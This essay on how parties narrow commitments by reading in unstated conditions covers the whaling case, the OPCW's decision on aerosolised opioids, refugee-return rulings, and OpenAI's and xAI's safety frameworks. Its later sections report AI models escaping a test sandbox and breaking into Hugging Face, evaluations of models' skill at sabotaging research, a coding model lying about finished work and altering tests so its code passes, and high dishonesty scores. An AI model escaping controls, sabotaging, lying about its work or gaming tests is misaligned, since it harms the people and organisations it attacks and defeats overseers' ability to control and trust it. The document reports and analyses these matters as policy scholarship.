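| Antarctic minke whale | 850, plus or minus 10 per cent | 853 in the first season, about 450 a year on average, 103 in 2012–13 |
| Fin whale | 50, after a two-year trial | 18 in the first seven seasons together |
| Humpback whale | 50, after a two-year trial | None |

JARPA II's minke target was about double that of the first programme's last years. By the time of the judgment, Japan had killed about 3,600 minke whales under JARPA II and could cite two peer-reviewed papers. Neither dealt with the programme's stated aims, and one used data from seven whales and the other from two. Japanese researchers had also given three presentations at symposia and sent eight papers to the Commission's Scientific Committee, but six of these were cruise reports. The International Court of Justice accepted that the main results would come only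 after the full research periods of six and twelve years. But the first six-year period had ended in 2011, and the court still found the output limited.

### How the court tested the exception

Australia took Japan to the court in 2010, and New Zealand intervened. Since Article VIII lets a government set the conditions it thinks fit, Japan argued that the government issuing a permit was best placed to judge the research. It said the court could intervene only if the decision was arbitrary, manifestly unreasonable or in bad faith. Near the end of the hearings, Japan accepted a stricter test of whether the decision was objectively reasonable.

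The court agreed that a government has discretion to refuse a permit or attach conditions to it. But it said that whether the killing is for research "cannot depend simply on that State's perception". If it did, Article VIII would exempt any whaling that a government called research. The court then interpreted the phrase "for purposes of scientific research" in two parts.

The court first asked whether JARPA II involved scientific research. Australia proposed four criteria: research should have defined and achievable aims, use appropriate methods (killing whales only if nothing else would work), undergo peer review and avoid harming whale stocks. The court thought these mostly described what one of Australia's experts considered good research, and declined to read them into the treaty. It offered no definition of its own. Because JARPA II collected and analysed data systematically and its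 aims fitted the Commission's guidelines, the court accepted that it could broadly count as research.

The harder question was whether Japan killed the whales *for purposes of* that research. The court examined whether the programme's design and implementation were reasonable in relation to its stated aims. Individual officials' other motives, such as preserving jobs or supplying meat, did not matter as long as the research aims alone justified the number of whales killed. Japan could sell the meat to pay for the research, but it could not raise money by killing more whales than the research reasonably needed.

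The court took Japan's aims as given and expected Japan to explain how they led to its catch targets, so Australia did not have to prove that Japan was lying about its motives.

Japan's research plan shows how much the targets depended on a few choices. One of the things Japan wanted to measure was the proportion of mature female minke whales that were pregnant. Assuming that 90 per cent were pregnant at the start, its scientists calculated how many whales they would need each year to detect a decline:

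| Yearly decline to detect | Whales per year over six years | Whales per year over twelve years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 1,617 | 213 |
| 1.5 per cent | 663 | 87 |
| 2 per cent | 348 | 45 |

A steady trend is easier to distinguish from random variation over a longer period. To detect a decline of 1.5 per cent a year, Japan would have to kill 3,978 whales over six years but only 1,044 over twelve. A scientist could have good reasons to choose six years, such as wanting an early warning, and the court did not rule that out. It objected that the plan gave no reason for the choice and that Japan changed its explanation during the hearings. Walløe, Japan's own expert witness, described the six-year period as arbitrary.

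For most of what Japan wanted to measure, its plan did not explain why Japan had chosen one rate of change over another that would have required fewer whales. Yet the choices kept leading to about 850 whales. Australia suspected that Japan had started with that number and worked backwards, and the court found that the missing explanations supported this suspicion.

The planned samples of the larger whales, by contrast, were too small. Japan used a twelve-year period for fin and humpback whales and set the target at 50 of each a year, although its own scientists had calculated that they needed at least 131 a year to detect a particular change in the age of sexual maturity. Its main ship could not haul the larger fin whales aboard, so the sample would not be random. Walløe thought this part of the programme was "not very well conceived". These flaws also weakened the case for killing so many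 minke whales, because Japan had justified the higher minke target by the need to compare species.

Japan blamed the low catches on a fire aboard the main ship and on sabotage by Sea Shepherd, an anti-whaling group. The court thought sabotage might explain some of the shortfall, but noted that the minke catch had already fallen to 505 and 551 in the two seasons before the incidents Japan described. Japan also said that smaller catches could still produce useful results if it accepted less precision or took longer. This damaged its case by suggesting that it had never needed a target of 850. If it did need that many, the programme was failing, yet Japan had not revised its aims or targets.

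The court also found no evidence that Japan had studied whether it could replace some of the killing with other methods, such as taking small tissue samples from live whales. Japan had submitted a paper to the Scientific Committee in 2007 that described lethal methods as "more desirable" because they could recover the cost of research. In 2012 the head of Japan's Fisheries Agency said the programme was necessary for a stable supply of minke meat, which he praised as sashimi. Under the court's test, his statement could not prove that the research was a sham, but it undermined Japan's claim that research whaling, unlike commercial whaling, also takes species of little commercial value.

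On 31 March 2014 the International Court of Justice ruled by 12 votes to 4 that Japan's JARPA II permits were not for scientific research. It ordered Japan to revoke them and to issue no more for that programme. It also held that any whaling outside Article VIII, except aboriginal subsistence whaling, is subject to the moratorium, even if nobody has shown it to be commercial. Otherwise a government whose research claim failed could have claimed that its whaling belonged to a third category that the convention did not regulate.

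### Objections to the judgment

Japan lost the case but won several of the legal arguments. The court agreed that Article VIII allows killing, and rejected Australia's claim that scientists may kill whales only when no other method is available. Australia had relied partly on Whaling Commission resolutions, but Japan had not supported many of them, so they did not count as a later agreement among all the parties on what the treaty meant. Other resolutions had passed by consensus, but they asked governments only to consider non-lethal methods. The court also found, by 13 votes to 3, that Japan had followed the procedure for submitting its plans to the Scientific Committee. Australia never argued that the planned catches would harm whale stocks.

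Hisashi Owada, the Japanese judge among the four dissenters, made the most thorough case against the majority's approach. He argued that the convention gives governments the power to issue permits, that a court should presume they use it in good faith, and that reviewing the science is the Scientific Committee's job. He objected that the majority had promised not to judge scientific merit but then examined sample sizes, research periods and publications, using a test of reasonableness that does not appear in Article VIII. Owada would have asked only whether the programme rested on coherent reasoning and had respectable scientific support, even from a minority of specialists.

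A related objection is that research can be flawed and still count as research. For example, a biologist who uses too many mice because of a statistical mistake is still doing biology. The court never decided what the extra whales were for, and it said it did not need to decide whether JARPA II looked like commercial whaling.

This objection is not convincing because Japan made more than one or two mistakes. It had years to explain its figures, and its own expert agreed that the explanations had not always been clear. The Scientific Committee could not have done the court's job because it had no power to block a permit. It usually did not adopt a majority view when its members disagreed, and 63 of its participants refused to take part in the 2005 review of JARPA II because they had not finished reviewing the first programme. The reasonableness test did come from the judges, as Owada says,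 but if they had deferred as much as he wanted, a government could have kept the exemption with a weak plan and a few sympathetic scientists.

### What Japan did after losing

Japan accepted the judgment and killed no whales in the Antarctic in the 2014–15 season. But the court had refused Australia's request to bar Japan from issuing any other permits for whaling that was not really research, because the convention already forbade such permits. It said only that it expected Japan to take its reasoning into account in future.

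Japan resumed research whaling in the Antarctic in late 2015 under a new programme, NEWREP-A. Japan dropped fin and humpback whales from the programme, set a target of 333 minke whales a year for twelve years, and explained at greater length how it had arrived at that number. The new target was far below the earlier target of 850, but above the 170 minke whales Japan caught in 2010–11 and the 103 it caught in 2012–13. An expert panel convened by the Whaling Commission concluded in 2015 that Japan had still not shown why it needed to kill whales at all. Japan went ahead anyway and caught its full 333 each season.

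The judgment may have made research whaling more disciplined without reducing it much. Japan had fixed the most obvious faults the court had found, and in a second case the court would have had to examine the new programme's figures from the beginning.

Japan also made it much harder to bring a second case in the same court. The International Court of Justice can hear a dispute between states only if both have accepted its jurisdiction. Japan had accepted it in a general declaration in 2007, which Australia relied on in the first case. In October 2015 Japan replaced that declaration with one that excluded disputes about research on living resources of the sea, or their conservation, management or exploitation. The new declaration did not change Japan's obligations under the whaling convention, but Australia could no longer rely on Japan's general acceptance of jurisdiction to have the court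 enforce them.

In September 2018 the Whaling Commission rejected a Japanese proposal to allow some commercial whaling again. That December Japan announced that it would withdraw from the convention, and it left on 30 June 2019. The next day its whalers resumed commercial hunting in Japanese waters, and Japan ended its research whaling in the Antarctic. By leaving, Japan gave up its claim to the research exemption there and was no longer bound by the moratorium.

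### The Moscow theatre siege and the law-enforcement exception

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans its parties from developing, producing, stockpiling or using chemical weapons. Because factories, farms and hospitals use many toxic chemicals, the convention counts a toxic chemical as a weapon unless it is meant for a permitted purpose, in types and quantities consistent with that purpose. One permitted purpose is "law enforcement including domestic riot control", so police can use tear gas on a crowd, although the convention forbids armies to use it as a method of warfare.

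In October 2002 armed Chechen militants took more than 800 people hostage in a Moscow theatre and threatened to blow it up. After three days Russian forces pumped an anaesthetic aerosol into the building and stormed it. About 130 hostages died, almost all from the effects of the chemical and inadequate medical care afterwards. Russia's health minister said the substance was based on fentanyl, an extremely strong opioid painkiller.

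Tear gas irritates the eyes and airways, and the effect soon wears off. Fentanyl and its relatives act on the brain and spinal cord, and an overdose stops a person breathing. Whether the exception covers such chemicals depends partly on the word "including". One reading is that if law enforcement *includes* riot control, it must also cover something more, and that governments could have written a limit to tear gas if they had wanted one. On this reading, the chemical Russia used to rescue hostages on its own territory was permitted.

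There is also a practical argument for allowing such chemicals, since an ordinary assault might have given the militants time to set off their bombs. In 2011 the European Court of Human Rights found that Russia's decision to use the gas had not violated the hostages' right to life, but that the poor planning of the rescue and medical care had. The court was not applying the Chemical Weapons Convention, but its judgment makes it hard to dismiss the decision as simply reckless.

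Opponents of the broad reading rely on the phrase about types and quantities. The chemical has to suit law enforcement, and they argue that an aerosol of this kind cannot. The Scientific Advisory Board of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the body that implements the convention, explained why in a 2018 report: an aerosol spreads unevenly, people react to it differently, and the police need it to work fast.

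Suppose a drug kills an average person at ten times the dose that makes them unconscious. An anaesthetist in a hospital can easily stay between the two doses. But in a theatre, someone near a vent may inhale four times as much as someone at the back, and a frail person may die at a third of the usual lethal dose. If the police release just enough to knock out a gunman at the back, a frail hostage near the vent inhales four times the knockout dose, when a little over three times is enough to kill them. The police cannot safely release less, because a gunman who stays awake might detonate a bomb.

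The worry extends beyond hostages. A government that is allowed to stockpile such chemicals for its police can develop aerosols, build devices to spread them and train people to use them, all of which would be useful in a war. An outsider would struggle to tell a police programme from a military one.

### The 2021 decision

Switzerland, Australia, the United States and others spent years trying to get the convention's parties to rule out this use. The OPCW's Executive Council recommended a decision in March 2021, and the parties' annual conference considered it that December. In a statement published by the OPCW, Switzerland regretted that consensus seemed impossible and asked for a roll-call vote. The conference adopted the decision by 85 votes to 10, according to LatestLY, with 52 countries as co-sponsors.

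The OPCW's *Understanding Regarding the Aerosolised Use of Central Nervous System-Acting Chemicals* (2021) says that such use "is understood to be inconsistent with law enforcement purposes". The convention's definition of a chemical weapon extends the effect of this statement beyond use. If law enforcement does not include spraying these chemicals, a police force that makes or stores them for spraying has no permitted purpose for them. They are then chemical weapons, and the convention bans developing and stockpiling them as well as using them.

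Russia voted against the decision. According to TASS, its representative, Alexander Shulgin, complained that the decision did not specify the chemicals it was meant to ban, and said that about 10,000 such substances had uses in agriculture, medicine and other fields. The objection about other uses is weak, because the decision covers only aerosols for law enforcement. His complaint about specificity is stronger, because the decision has no list of chemicals or precise test, only the Advisory Board's description of substances that act mainly on the central nervous system and whose effects usually go beyond brief sensory irritation.

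Shulgin also said that the decision ran counter to the convention. An objector could argue that the majority had amended the treaty while claiming to interpret it. A formal amendment needs votes in favour from a majority of all the parties and no votes against. The decision had 85 votes in favour, fewer than half of the OPCW's 193 member states, and ten against. Palestine abstained for a similar reason. In a statement to the conference, published by the OPCW, it said that it supported efforts to prohibit this use but was defending the convention's "procedural and substantive integrity".

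The majority could reply that it had added no new prohibition. The convention already required chemicals to be of a type consistent with law enforcement, and the conference had applied this condition to what scientists knew about aerosols. This is a good argument on the merits, but it does not prove that the other parties agreed. In the whaling case, the International Court of Justice had refused to treat resolutions that Japan did not support as an agreement between all the parties. By the same reasoning, a vote of 85 to 10 cannot show that Russia shares the new reading. The Whaling Commission's resolutions are recommendations, whereas the chemical weapons treaty lets the conference take decisions on any question related to the treaty, but whether that power includes binding a dissenting state to an interpretation is open to dispute. Consensus would have avoided the problem, as it does when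 the parties to the Biological Weapons Convention record shared understandings at their review conferences.

### A judgment on one programme and a decision on a whole class

The whaling judgment was binding on Japan, and the court had tested the programme against hundreds of pages of evidence, but the ruling applied to only one set of permits. The court drew no conclusions about the legality of the first JARPA programme, left "scientific research" undefined and allowed lethal research to continue if the number of whales killed was justified. Japan could therefore design another programme, and it could withdraw the consent that had let the court hear the case.

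The chemical weapons conference did not investigate anyone. It noted in its decision that such chemicals have killed people in law enforcement, but it did not name Russia or the theatre, or say whether the 2002 operation was lawful. But the decision covers every police force and every chemical of this kind, including those not yet invented. A government cannot avoid it by writing a better research plan or refusing a court's jurisdiction. It can dispute the decision's authority, as Russia does, but its chemists and police would then be working on something that 85 governments have called a chemical weapon.

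The decision does not cover other ways of delivering these chemicals, such as a dart or an injection. It also doesn't address other permitted purposes, such as medicine or protection against chemical attack, so a government could still do some of the same research by describing it as work for one of those purposes.

The conference based its understanding on "the current state of scientific and technological progress" and asked the Advisory Board to keep reviewing the subject. If chemists developed an aerosol that reliably put people to sleep without killing them, the argument about types and quantities would be much weaker. Governments that wanted to use the aerosol would have a reason to ask the conference to reconsider, though the danger that a police stockpile could supply an army would be as great as before.

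## Reading an unstated condition into a commitment

A party can narrow a promise that seems to apply whenever X happens by saying that Y must happen too. The promise then no longer covers cases of X without Y. The party does not need to find an exception in the text, because on its account the promise never covered those cases.

Unstated conditions are often reasonable. A shop that promises to replace any kettle that breaks within a year does not owe a replacement to a customer who hit the kettle with a hammer, and the customer would probably have agreed to that condition if anyone had mentioned it. A condition is harder to accept if the people relying on the promise would have refused it, or if the promisor first mentions it when the duty has become burdensome.

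### Returning Haitians from the high seas

Under Article 33 of the 1951 Refugee Convention, no state may "expel or return ('refouler') a refugee in any manner whatsoever" to a territory where the refugee's life or freedom would be threatened because of race, religion, nationality, political opinion or membership of a social group. The United States accepted this duty in 1968 by joining a protocol to the convention. The article does not mention where the refugee has to be when the state sends him back.

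From 1981 the US Coast Guard stopped boats carrying Haitians towards Florida, under an agreement with Haiti's government. American officials questioned the passengers at sea, and President Reagan promised in his order that they would not return any refugee without consent. In September 1991 the Haitian army overthrew President Jean-Bertrand Aristide, and within about six months the Coast Guard had picked up more than 34,000 people. In May 1992 President George H. W. Bush ordered it to take Haitians home without first checking whether they were refugees. Bill Clinton, who had attacked the policy during his campaign, kept it after he became president.

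The US Supreme Court upheld the policy by eight votes to one in *Sale v. Haitian Centers Council* (1993). It held that neither American immigration law nor Article 33 protected people the Coast Guard had stopped in international waters. For the United States, the duty not to return refugees to danger now covered only those who had already reached American territory.

Justice John Paul Stevens, who wrote for the majority, began with the exception in the article's second paragraph. A refugee cannot claim protection if there are reasonable grounds for thinking him a danger to the security of "the country in which he is". A person on the high seas is not in any country, so no state could use this exception against him. If the first paragraph applied at sea, a dangerous refugee on a boat would be better protected than one on land. Stevens thought this absurd and concluded that neither paragraph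 applied at sea.

He also relied on the French word in brackets. Dictionaries translated *refouler* as "repulse", "repel" or "drive back", which suggested to him that "return" meant turning people away at a border, not carrying them to a particular place. The records of the 1951 conference gave him some support. The Swiss delegate had said that "return" applied only to refugees who had already entered a country. The Dutch delegate had asked the conference to record his understanding that the article did not cover mass migrations across frontiers, and nobody had objected.

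Stevens conceded that the drafters might never have imagined a government collecting refugees at sea and returning them to the country they had fled. He wrote that doing so might even "violate the spirit of Article 33", but that a treaty's general humanitarian purpose could not bind states to duties outside their territory that they had not contemplated.

Justice Harry Blackmun, the lone dissenter, argued that to return people is to take them back, and the Coast Guard was taking Haitians back to Haiti. He read Article 33 as limiting where a state may send a refugee, regardless of where it sends him from. He quoted a French newspaper that had used *refouler* to describe what the Coast Guard was doing. He considered the delegates' remarks fragments that the conference had never voted on and that probably represented a minority view. The exception lets states deport dangerous refugees from their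 own soil, which he thought hardly shows that the drafters wanted to let states seize harmless ones elsewhere.

Blackmun had the stronger argument. The drafters knew how to limit an article to a state's territory, since Article 32 restricts the expulsion of refugees "lawfully in their territory". Stevens also overstated the absurdity. Article 33 does not oblige a state to admit anyone; it only forbids handing refugees to their persecutors. A coast guard that meets a dangerous refugee at sea can still take him to a safe third country or leave his boat alone.

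The conference record is the majority's most interesting evidence because it suggests that some governments believed they were accepting a duty limited to their own territory. But under the law of treaties, such records can settle a meaning only when the text is unclear, and two delegates' remarks are weak evidence of what all the parties agreed. American practice also counted against the majority's reading. The United States had screened Haitians at sea for eleven years, though the government could say, as Reagan had about testing missile defences, that it did so as a matter of policy and not because the treaty required it.

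### The UN refugee agency and the European court disagree

The Supreme Court's reading settled the question for American courts but not for the other parties to the convention. The international bodies that later considered the question mostly agreed with Blackmun, including the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights in 1997, in a case about the same Haitians.

In an advisory opinion of January 2007, the UN refugee agency, UNHCR, concluded that the duty in Article 33 applies wherever a state exercises jurisdiction, including on the high seas and in another state's territory. In its view, the test is whether the refugee is under the state's effective control and authority. UNHCR argued from the ordinary meaning of "return", the words "in any manner whatsoever", the convention's purpose of protecting refugees, and the absence from this article of the territorial limits that appear in others.

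UNHCR's test also contains an unstated condition, since Article 33 does not mention control. But a state can hardly return people over whom it has no control, so this condition barely narrows the duty. The Supreme Court's condition excluded every refugee whom a navy reached before they landed from the duty's protection.

The convention requires its parties to cooperate with UNHCR in supervising how they apply it, so the agency's opinion deserves attention, but it does not bind them. The American government replied later in 2007 that it disagreed. As long as they disagree, neither UNHCR nor the United States can claim that all the parties share its reading.

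In *Hirsi Jamaa and Others v. Italy* (2012), the European Court of Human Rights reached the opposite result from the Supreme Court on very similar facts. In May 2009, 35 nautical miles south of Lampedusa, Italian ships stopped about 200 people who had left Libya by boat. The Italians took them aboard military ships and returned them to Tripoli, a voyage of about ten hours, without identifying them or telling them where they were going. Eleven Somalis and thirteen Eritreans from the group brought the case.

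The court was applying the European Convention on Human Rights, so its judgment could not overrule *Sale* or decide what Article 33 means. The convention has no article on returning refugees, but the court has long held that the convention's ban on torture and inhuman treatment also forbids states to send people where they face a real risk of such treatment. The convention does contain an express condition, that states owe these duties to everyone "within their jurisdiction". Italy said it had only carried out a rescue and had never had the passengers under its full control. The court found that they had been on Italian military ships with Italian crews, under Italy's continuous and exclusive control, and ruled unanimously against Italy.

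Italy also argued that it could not have "expelled" people who had never entered the country. In a protocol to the European convention, one article forbids a state to expel its own nationals from its territory, and the next forbids the collective expulsion of foreigners without mentioning territory. The court took this difference as a sign that the ban on collective expulsion could apply at sea. Articles 32 and 33 of the Refugee Convention allow the same kind of argument.

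A state can also avoid a test based on control. In 2017 Italy agreed to fund and equip the Libyan coast guard, which then stopped many of the boats that Italian ships might have reached. The passengers still ended up in Libya, but because they were never aboard an Italian ship, it became much harder to show that Italy had controlled them.

### The safeguard OpenAI said it did not owe

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, on 5 February 2026. It was the first model the company treated as High in cybersecurity, the level at which a model removes existing obstacles to large-scale hacking. OpenAI had no definite proof that the model was that capable, but treated it as High because the company could not rule this out. The model had passed the thresholds on all three of OpenAI's sets of hacking tests.

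The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires security controls against theft of such a model and, before outsiders can use it, safeguards against misuse. The framework also requires safeguards against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment". Internal deployment means use by OpenAI's own employees, and a misaligned model is one that pursues aims its developer did not intend, for instance by deceiving staff or sabotaging research.

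The Midas Project accused OpenAI of releasing the model without this last protection, which would violate California's Senate Bill 53 and the company's own policy. OpenAI told Nolan that it was "confident in our compliance". The company said its framework required misalignment safeguards only if a model combined High hacking ability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work on its own for long periods. It said GPT-5.3-Codex had not demonstrated that combination.

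OpenAI's defence depended on the autonomy condition, because the company did not claim that its existing precautions would have been enough or that internal use was too small to count. It had been monitoring internal use of its coding models for five months, but the system reviewed their activity only afterwards. OpenAI conceded in the system card that such monitoring could not prevent harm in a way that would be "adequate for a Safeguards Report", the document in which the company shows that its protections suffice. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex* also describes how staff had used early versions of the model to improve training and help deploy later ones.

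### The wording of the clause

The framework's main table lists the risks that each level of capability creates in one column and the safeguards in another. In the row for High cybersecurity, the safeguards column requires protection against misalignment for large-scale internal deployment and does not mention autonomy. Autonomy appears in the risks column, where the stated concern is that, "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability", a model able to escape OpenAI's technical controls could undermine the company's ability to manage every other risk.

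OpenAI in effect applies the condition in the first column to the safeguards in the second. The argument has some force, because the framework calls these safeguards "risk-specific". If the misalignment safeguards are meant for this one risk, and the risk arises only when a model is both skilled at hacking and able to act alone, it is natural to think that the safeguards are needed only then.

But the drafters put conditions in the safeguards column when they wanted them there. Misuse safeguards are for "external deployment" and misalignment safeguards are for "large-scale internal deployment". The drafters could have added "of models with long-range autonomy" but did not. That column lists what OpenAI must do, so readers will look there to find out when it must act.

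A second table covers capabilities that OpenAI was still researching. Its listed response to long-range autonomy is to "require a 'misalignment' safeguards report" if a model has High or Critical capabilities in any tracked category. Since the row is about autonomy, OpenAI can read it as applying to a model that has long-range autonomy and has also reached High in a tracked category. Read literally, the sentence requires a report for every model that reaches High, including the earlier GPT-5 models that OpenAI had treated as High in biology, which is probably more than the company meant.

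Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, said the framework did not look ambiguous to him. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding*, agreed and added that the stricter policy was the right one anyway. Gallagher, who writes for the Midas Project's side of the dispute, reports that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, also found the language clear. Mowshowitz says Adler looked into the company's explanations and was not convinced.

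They are right about the safeguards column, but "unambiguous" is a little strong for the whole document. The second table does connect misalignment safeguards with autonomy, so a reader who began there could reach OpenAI's view. Even so, the clause that most directly governs a model with High hacking ability has no autonomy condition.

### What OpenAI may have meant

OpenAI may still be telling the truth about its intentions. The framework's method is to work out how a harm could happen in a particular deployment and then choose safeguards to prevent it. Its appendix on misalignment is about models that can "autonomously execute a severe harm". Someone drafting the table with this in mind could easily have left the condition out of one cell because it seemed obvious.

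The timing makes the explanation harder to believe. In the safety report for the first model the clause applied to, OpenAI wrote that it had "recently realized" the wording was ambiguous. It provided no earlier draft or internal guidance showing that its staff had always read the clause this way. The Midas Project argued that if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release.

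The appendix also creates a problem for OpenAI because it already covers models that cannot act alone. "Lack of Autonomous Capability" is one of several claims the company can use to show that its protection against misalignment is good enough. The appendix suggests supporting this claim with evaluations of long-range autonomy that show the model cannot act alone in the way the company fears. Although OpenAI calls its appendix illustrative, the appendix treats a lack of autonomy as a way of meeting the duty, whereas the February note treats autonomy as a condition for having the duty at all.

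The difference affects who has to prove what:

| What is known about the model's autonomy | Duty as the safeguards column has it | Duty as OpenAI reads it |
|---|---|---|
| It can work alone for long periods | OpenAI must have safeguards | OpenAI must have safeguards |
| Reliable tests show that it cannot | OpenAI can meet the duty by citing the tests | No duty |
| There are no reliable tests | OpenAI must have other safeguards | Depends on who gets the benefit of the doubt |

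GPT-5.3-Codex belonged in the last row. In the same system card, OpenAI admitted that it had no "robust evaluations and thresholding for long-range autonomy" and had relied on substitutes, such as a public test of how well models do command-line tasks. A spokesperson said that these tests had not shown long-range autonomy and that company experts had confirmed the result.

Other evidence in the card is mixed. The security company Irregular gave the model exercises in planning and carrying out a multi-stage cyberattack, and it solved none of them. That supports OpenAI, since the framework defines long-range autonomy as the ability to complete something like an entire cyberattack without human direction, which is much more than writing code for a long time. But OpenAI also wrote that the model's results on its own simulated networks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". American government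 testers saw the model still making progress on hard hacking tasks after tens of hours. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found it better at sabotaging AI research than any model it had tested before, and noted that such gains may weaken safety arguments that rely on a model's inability to do harm. Apollo had told the model to commit sabotage in short, artificial tasks, so the result shows that it has some of the necessary skill, but not that it would use that skill or avoid being caught.

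Mowshowitz made an argument that works even if OpenAI's reading is right. OpenAI treated the model as High in hacking because it could not rule that level out, and he thought it should have been just as cautious about autonomy. His wording is slightly off, because the framework has no High level for autonomy. Version 2 had moved autonomy from the tracked categories to the research categories, and *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a commentary on the new version, criticised the move because autonomy was developing so fast. OpenAI could therefore answer that it had no threshold to rule out. But it would then be conceding that it had made a safety duty depend on a condition it had neither defined precisely nor learned to measure. That lets the company decide whether the duty applies by choosing how to treat what it does not know.

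### Who gets to settle the reading

Within OpenAI, the framework gives the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of the company's leaders, the final say when it is unclear whether the framework covers a model. That rule does not quite fit this dispute, because nobody doubted that the framework covered GPT-5.3-Codex. The dispute was about which safeguards it required. The group only makes recommendations on safeguards. The chief executive or a designee makes the final decision and also appoints the group's members. A board committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

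OpenAI could have changed the rule through this process. It describes the framework as a living document, and updates go through the same steps of recommendation and decision. If it had published a new version in January with the autonomy condition in the safeguards column, critics would have said it was weakening its policy, but the Midas Project could hardly have accused it of breaking the new text in February. OpenAI instead called the change a clarification and applied the condition to a model it was already releasing.

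OpenAI's authority over its own framework does not extend to the statute. California's attorney general can ask a court to decide whether OpenAI followed the framework, and a judge would not have to accept the company's account of what it had meant. The judge might well look at the wording first and ask how a reasonable reader would have understood it. The attorney general's office told Nolan in February that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no court or regulator has publicly ruled on the allegation.

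### After the attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that two models had escaped from an isolated test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. One was the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other was a stronger, unreleased model. The models were said to have operated independently for days (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...*). OpenAI was already treating GPT-5.6 as High in cybersecurity.

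That appears to satisfy both parts of OpenAI's reading, so the company could no longer use its February argument to excuse missing safeguards. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project told Nolan that OpenAI had said in February that its model lacked long-range autonomy, but that the model that hacked Hugging Face clearly had it, "so where are the safeguards now?" OpenAI did not say whether it had put them in place, but promised a technical report once it had finished its review.

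Later models carried out the attack, so the incident does not prove that GPT-5.3-Codex had the same ability. But it shows how little time a company may have between a model that seems to lack autonomy and one that has it. The framework had listed bypassing "sandboxing or monitoring services" as a risk, and OpenAI's models got out of a sandbox about five months after the company explained why the safeguard was not yet due.

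It also set off an argument about whether the models had reached the framework's Critical level, at which OpenAI has promised to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. Several experts thought they had. Johnston agreed on a plain reading of the framework, but he admitted that OpenAI could dispute this. One way to reach Critical is to find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended systems, and the flaws used against Hugging Face may not have included the most severe kind. This severity requirement is at least written in the framework. A model can also reach Critical by devising and carrying out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target from only a general goal, and that test has no severity requirement.

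In February, OpenAI promised to make its intended meaning more explicit in future versions of the framework. In July, the passages Nolan quoted still matched the April 2025 version. Axios reported in August that OpenAI would rewrite its safety rules because of the attack. If the company openly adds the autonomy condition, readers will know what it promises from then on, but the new wording cannot show what the old wording required of GPT-5.3-Codex.

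The same month, OpenAI asked California to add rules to its AI safety law, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Duties in a statute are harder for a developer to narrow on its own. For example, KQED notes that the law already requires the largest developers to report critical safety incidents to the state. A company can argue about what counts as critical, but it cannot settle the question by announcing what it had intended.

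### xAI's limit on lying

OpenAI's condition at least had some basis in the framework's text. In August 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI published a safety framework with a much simpler rule. xAI would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. MASK first asks a model neutral questions to find out what it believes, then gives it a reason to say something else, such as an instruction to defend a company's false claim. A false answer counts as a lie only if it contradicts the model's earlier answer, so mistakes are not counted.

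About a week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, a programming model that had lied in 71.9 per cent of cases. According to Gallagher, xAI said the threshold did not apply because the model was designed for coding. xAI thereby narrowed a rule about models to one about models for general use.

The exemption makes some sense. Programmers use a coding model mainly to write and change code, and they seldom ask it to defend a false press release. A high score on MASK may therefore be a poor guide to how the model behaves in normal use, and xAI might have been right to choose a different test for coding models. But xAI had published the rule only days earlier, presumably knowing it was about to release a coding model, and it could have included the exemption then.

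The purpose of the rule also counts against the exemption. xAI used the honesty threshold to guard against loss of control, in which people can no longer direct or stop an AI system. Gallagher argues that this danger may be greater with a coding model, because it acts on computer systems instead of only answering questions. Honesty matters in ordinary programming too. Mowshowitz quotes a programmer who was otherwise delighted with GPT-5.3-Codex but complained that it would "still lie about finishing work" and change tests so that its code passed them, as he said other models did. This is one user's experience with a different company's model, but a coding model has many opportunities to lie in this way.

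The watchdog AI Lab Watch noticed the discrepancy in xAI's own documents. Its founder, Zach Stein-Perlman, told The Information in autumn 2025 that xAI was violating its policy "and trying to do so quietly". Outsiders could make this accusation with more confidence than the one against OpenAI, because xAI had published both the limit (50) and the score (71.9), and they did not need to assess anything as hard to measure as autonomy. The only remaining dispute was whether the rule had ever been limited to models for general use.

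xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking, which scored 49 per cent. It could deploy that model without reading any condition into the rule, though by the company's own test the model still lied almost half the time.

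## How AI companies rewrite their own safety frameworks

xAI ended the argument over its honesty limit by removing the limit. Its framework of December 2025 still made deployment depend on "a dishonesty rate of less than 1 out of 2 on MASK". In June 2026 the company replaced that number with a general test of whether each risk it identifies is acceptable. According to Zhu, xAI published no explanation of the new version and no list of what was different.

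A company that wrote its own safety pledge can make it cover less by changing the words. A government that wants a treaty to cover less usually has to reinterpret the existing text, because changing it requires the other parties' consent. Either way, the commitment can come to cover fewer cases without the agreement of anyone who relied on it.

Rewriting a framework is more candid than reinterpreting a treaty in one respect, since anyone can read the new text and see what the company now promises. But a reinterpreted treaty keeps its old words, which critics can still quote. When a company replaces a framework, the old version may disappear from its website, and an auditor who checks the company against the current text will mistake the reduced promise for the full one. Zhu had to get fourteen documents from the Internet Archive, a library of saved web pages, and could not find three others.

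### How to count silent changes

In a study completed in September 2026, Zhu tried to measure how much of this rewriting an outsider could learn about from the companies' own accounts. Zhu collected the public versions of twelve developers' frameworks, along with the accompanying changelogs and announcements. Seven of the developers had issued more than one version, and Zhu compared twelve pairs of consecutive versions. For each pair, Zhu checked what had happened to every commitment in the earlier version, then looked for new ones in the later version. This produced 710 rows, each classifying a commitment as unchanged, stronger, weaker, removed, moved to another document or new.

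For each material change, Zhu asked whether someone who read only the company's account of the revision would learn that the commitment had changed, and in which direction. A change was material if it affected a commitment's scope, strength or any of the four other features the study tracks.

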